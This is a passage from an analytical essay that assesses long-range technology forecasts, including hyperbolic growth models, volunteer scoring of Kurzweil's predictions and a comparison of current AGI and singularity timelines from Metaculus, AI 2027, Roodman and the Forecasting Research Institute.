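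The past errors of similar forecasts are usually a good guide to how far a new forecast might miss. Pielke gives an example from 1997, when forecasters predicted that the Red River would crest at 49 feet at Grand Forks, North Dakota. Residents had survived a crest of 48.8 feet in 1979 and took comfort from the small difference. The river reached 54 feet and caused $2 billion in damage. Such forecasts were normally off by about 10%, but nobody had made this clear to the town.

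Dates for infinite growth have a poor record. Hanson's best hyperbolic fit to world product reached infinity in 2004, and Panov's calculation from his list of milestones gave the same year. The population data never determined a single date. Johansen and Sornette refitted the record up to 1998 and found that curves ending in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the acceleration. When they estimated the date from the data, they got 2078. They settled on 2052, give or take ten years, only after adding oscillations that get faster as the date approaches. *End of the world in 2026?* finds that a date near 2100 also fits reasonably well.

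The method also fails with a later date. Johansen and Sornette's curve, which has its singularity in 2078, implies that population should have grown by about three-quarters between 2000 and 2020, but it grew by just over a quarter. They took the singularity as a sign that growth was about to change character, not as a prediction of infinite population, and suggested that the change might already have begun, since the growth rate had peaked around 1970. This interpretation has held up much better than any of the dates, but it is also much harder to refute because it doesn't specify what the new pattern will be.

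### Scoring Kurzweil

In 1999, Kurzweil published his predictions for 2009 and 2019 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He scored the 147 predictions for 2009 himself in *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010). He judged 115 entirely correct, 12 "essentially correct" (mostly meaning a few years late), 17 partially correct and 3 wrong.

IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that Kurzweil had a stake in the result, because his ventures, including a university that charged $15,000 for a nine-day course, depended on the credibility of his vision. Stuart Armstrong, who studied AI forecasts, was dissatisfied with the ratings he found online and didn't want to rely on his own judgement alone, so he asked volunteers to score the same book. In Armstrong's *Assessing Kurzweil*, nine people rated statements on a five-point scale from true to false, and a second group did the same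 through a volunteering website. Armstrong later recruited 34 people to judge 105 statements about 2019, and Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* reports the results.

| Scored by | Predictions for | True or weakly true | Undecided or partly true | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 2009 | 86% | 12% | 2% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 2009 | 42% | 12% | 46% |
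| Second group | 2009 | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| Armstrong's 34 volunteers | 2019 | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Much of the gap for 2009 comes from how generously people read the predictions. Kurzweil had written that personal computers would commonly be "embedded in clothing and jewelry". He marked this as true because people carried phones in their pockets and pinned music players to their blouses. He also marked as true his prediction that most portable computers would lack keyboards, because cameras and music players contain computers. These readings are defensible, but few people in 1999 would have understood the predictions that way, so I would give the volunteers' scores more weight.

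The percentages are still hard to interpret. Kurzweil predicted that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel and that local roads would still be conventional. One volunteer marked the first false and the second true, which gives him half credit even though the more important part was wrong. Predictions can also depend on one another, so someone who is right about chip prices can make a dozen correct statements about laptops, phones and supercomputers. Nobody asked other forecasters in 1999 to predict the same things, so there is no score to compare his with. Armstrong considers even 30% much better than chance, which is plausible for predictions this specific.

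The drop from 42% to 24% is easier to interpret because similar groups used the same scale. Kurzweil's predictions got worse as he looked further ahead, even though a theory of smooth exponential trends should be most useful over long periods, when linear thinking is least accurate.

Some readers defend Kurzweil by saying that he gets the events right but the dates wrong. Scoring his 1999 predictions for 2019 again in 2029 would test whether he was ten years early, and scoring them in 2039 would test whether change takes twice as long as he expects. The same corrections would move his 1999 forecast of human-level AI from 2029 to 2039 or 2059. But a single correction probably wouldn't suit all his predictions, because he did much better on some subjects than others.

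### Hardware, software and everyday life

Kurzweil's hardware forecasts are the best test of the method because they follow most directly from his price curve. In a 2001 essay, he estimated the brain's capacity at 20 million billion calculations per second. He expected supercomputers to reach that by 2010 and $1,000 to buy it around 2023, though elsewhere in the essay he said personal computers would reach it around 2020. Supercomputers reached it around 2013, which is close for a forecast of this kind.

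The forecast for $1,000 missed by much more. *kurzweils bad predictions about 2019* (2019), a critical blog post, compared his figure for a $6,000 machine with an Apple computer that cost over $10,000 and managed 11 trillion calculations per second. That is about 1,800 times too slow, though the post rounds this to 1,000. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because graphics cards offered more computing for the money. Kurzweil's own figure for 2024 shows a smaller shortfall, with $1,000 buying about 1/150 of his 2001 target. Closing that gap would take a little over seven doublings. At one doubling every 1.6 to 2.1 years, the range of recent estimates for graphics and machine-learning chips, $1,000 would buy a brain's worth of computing between about 2035 and 2039.

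If the brain needs only a trillion calculations per second, the lower figure he gave in 2024, then $1,000 bought enough computing power by roughly 2013 on the steady trend he described that year, but human-level AI did not follow. His two estimates are about twenty years of progress apart on that trend. A forecast with such a wide range can hardly fail, and it is little help in predicting when AI will match people.

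His software forecasts were better, although software is much harder to predict from the price of computing. A commenter on Armstrong's post, who had also graded the earlier set, thought Kurzweil overestimated how much hardware and biology would change but did well on software. Examples include live captions, translation apps for ordinary conversation, and the wide use of neural networks, which few people would have predicted in 1999 from the speech and translation systems of the time. In the 1980s, Kurzweil also predicted that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1998, and one did in 1997.

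He was least accurate about what people would do every day. He predicted that phone calls in 2019 would routinely include three-dimensional images projected into the eyes, and he also predicted a fully convincing artificial sense of touch. Every volunteer who rated either prediction marked it false. A chess program only had to win one match, but these predictions required new devices that worked well, were cheap, and appealed to most people more than what they already had.

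This is roughly what Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, since they distinguish what a method can do from what people adopt. Adoption can also speed up for reasons that technology trends don't capture. Kurzweil's prediction that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely was false in 2019 but came true for a while in 2020 because of the pandemic.

### When forecasters expected too little

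Forecasters who distrust trends also make mistakes, often in the opposite direction. Most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s would have forecast population more accurately with von Foerster's formula, even though it predicts an infinite population in 2026.

More recently, the median expert in one of the Forecasting Research Institute's regular surveys on AI expected the best system to score 14% on a hard programming benchmark in 2026. GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one of the benchmark's problem sets, more than twice the forecast, even though the experts were predicting only a short way ahead. Scores on other sets may differ, so the size of the miss is uncertain.

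Kurzweil expected too much of products in daily use, while the experts underestimated how well AI systems would do on a programming test. A forecaster could correct for both errors by predicting faster progress on benchmarks than the experts do and slower changes in ordinary life than Kurzweil does. The experts' error on that test doesn't justify moving every AI forecast earlier by the same amount.

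*AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI systems that take over programming and then AI research during 2027, after which progress becomes extremely fast. It is too early to check these main events. On Anthropic's index, Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research work in August 2026, up from under 1% six months earlier, so the scenario's timetable looks hard to meet but not absurd.

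### What current forecasts predict

Current forecasts differ by more than twenty years, partly because they predict different events. The forecasting site Metaculus has separate questions on "weakly general" AI and on a first general AI system, each defined by a list of tests. Its forecasts below are as of July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures come from its April and May 2026 survey, which included experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records.

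| Forecast | Event | Date | How far it depends on a trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | AI takes over programming, then AI research | 2027 | Partly: growing task lengths, plus judgement about feedback |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | One system passes a conversation test, two written tests and a video game | August 2028 | As much as each forecaster chooses |
| Kurzweil, human-level AI | AI can do anything a human can | 2029 | Heavily: computing prices, plus a guess about software |
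| Metaculus, general AI | One system passes a longer conversation test, exams and programming tasks, and assembles a model car | October 2032 | As much as each forecaster chooses |
| Kurzweil, singularity | People merge with much more intelligent machines | 2045 | Heavily |
| Roodman | World output becomes infinite in his model | 2047 (median) | Entirely |
| Institute's superforecasters | AI outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047 (median), if before 2100 | No set method |
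| Institute's experts | Same as above | 2050 (median), if before 2100 | No set method |

The two forecasts of 2047 agree only by coincidence. Roodman got his by fitting a curve to twelve thousand years of economic output, without reference to AI. The superforecasters estimated when AI would outperform professionals, and many of them may not have considered economic history.

The Institute's dates also sound earlier than they are, because they apply only if AI reaches that level before 2100. Its median expert put the chance of this at 80%, which implies roughly a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%) and a better-than-even chance only at a later date. This is approximate, since the two medians may come from different people. The standard is also demanding, because a system that outperformed nearly all lawyers, programmers and accountants wouldn't meet it if it was still worse than most therapists.

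World output is well behind the smooth path to Roodman's date of 2047. On a smooth curve with his exponent of 0.55, an economy 21 years from infinite output grows by about 8.7% a year, while world output is growing by roughly 3%. His model includes random shocks, so a sudden acceleration could still bring the date back within reach. Growth rates also fell short of von Foerster's formula before total population did.

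### Three events that need not arrive together

People often treat human-level AI, explosive growth and the singularity as one event with one date. Each could happen without the others.

Human-level AI need not cause explosive growth, because it might cost too much at first. Suppose a system can do everything a professional does, but costs $500 an hour to run when the professional costs $50. It would meet Kurzweil's definition of the human-level AI he predicts for 2029, but few employers would use it. If its running costs fell only as fast as chips have been getting cheaper, they would take five to seven years to reach $50 an hour. Better software could shorten the wait considerably. Even once the system was cheap enough, output would depend on how quickly people built power stations, factories and robots, and on which jobs the law reserved for humans.

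Explosive growth could also come before AI matches humans at every task. Hanson's argument only requires machines to do most important work about as well as people. An economy run largely by competent software and robots could double every few years while people were still better at research, diplomacy or raising children. A forecaster watching only for fully human-level AI would miss this growth.

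A singularity in Vinge's sense could begin inside one laboratory. Kurzweil's also requires connecting human brains to machines, so it depends on surgery or very small robots, on regulators, and on whether people want it.

Evidence for one of these dates is therefore only weak evidence for the others. If AI matched people at every task in 2029 while world output was still growing by about 3% a year, Kurzweil would have been right about his best-known date, but growth would have to more than triple to return to Roodman's curve.
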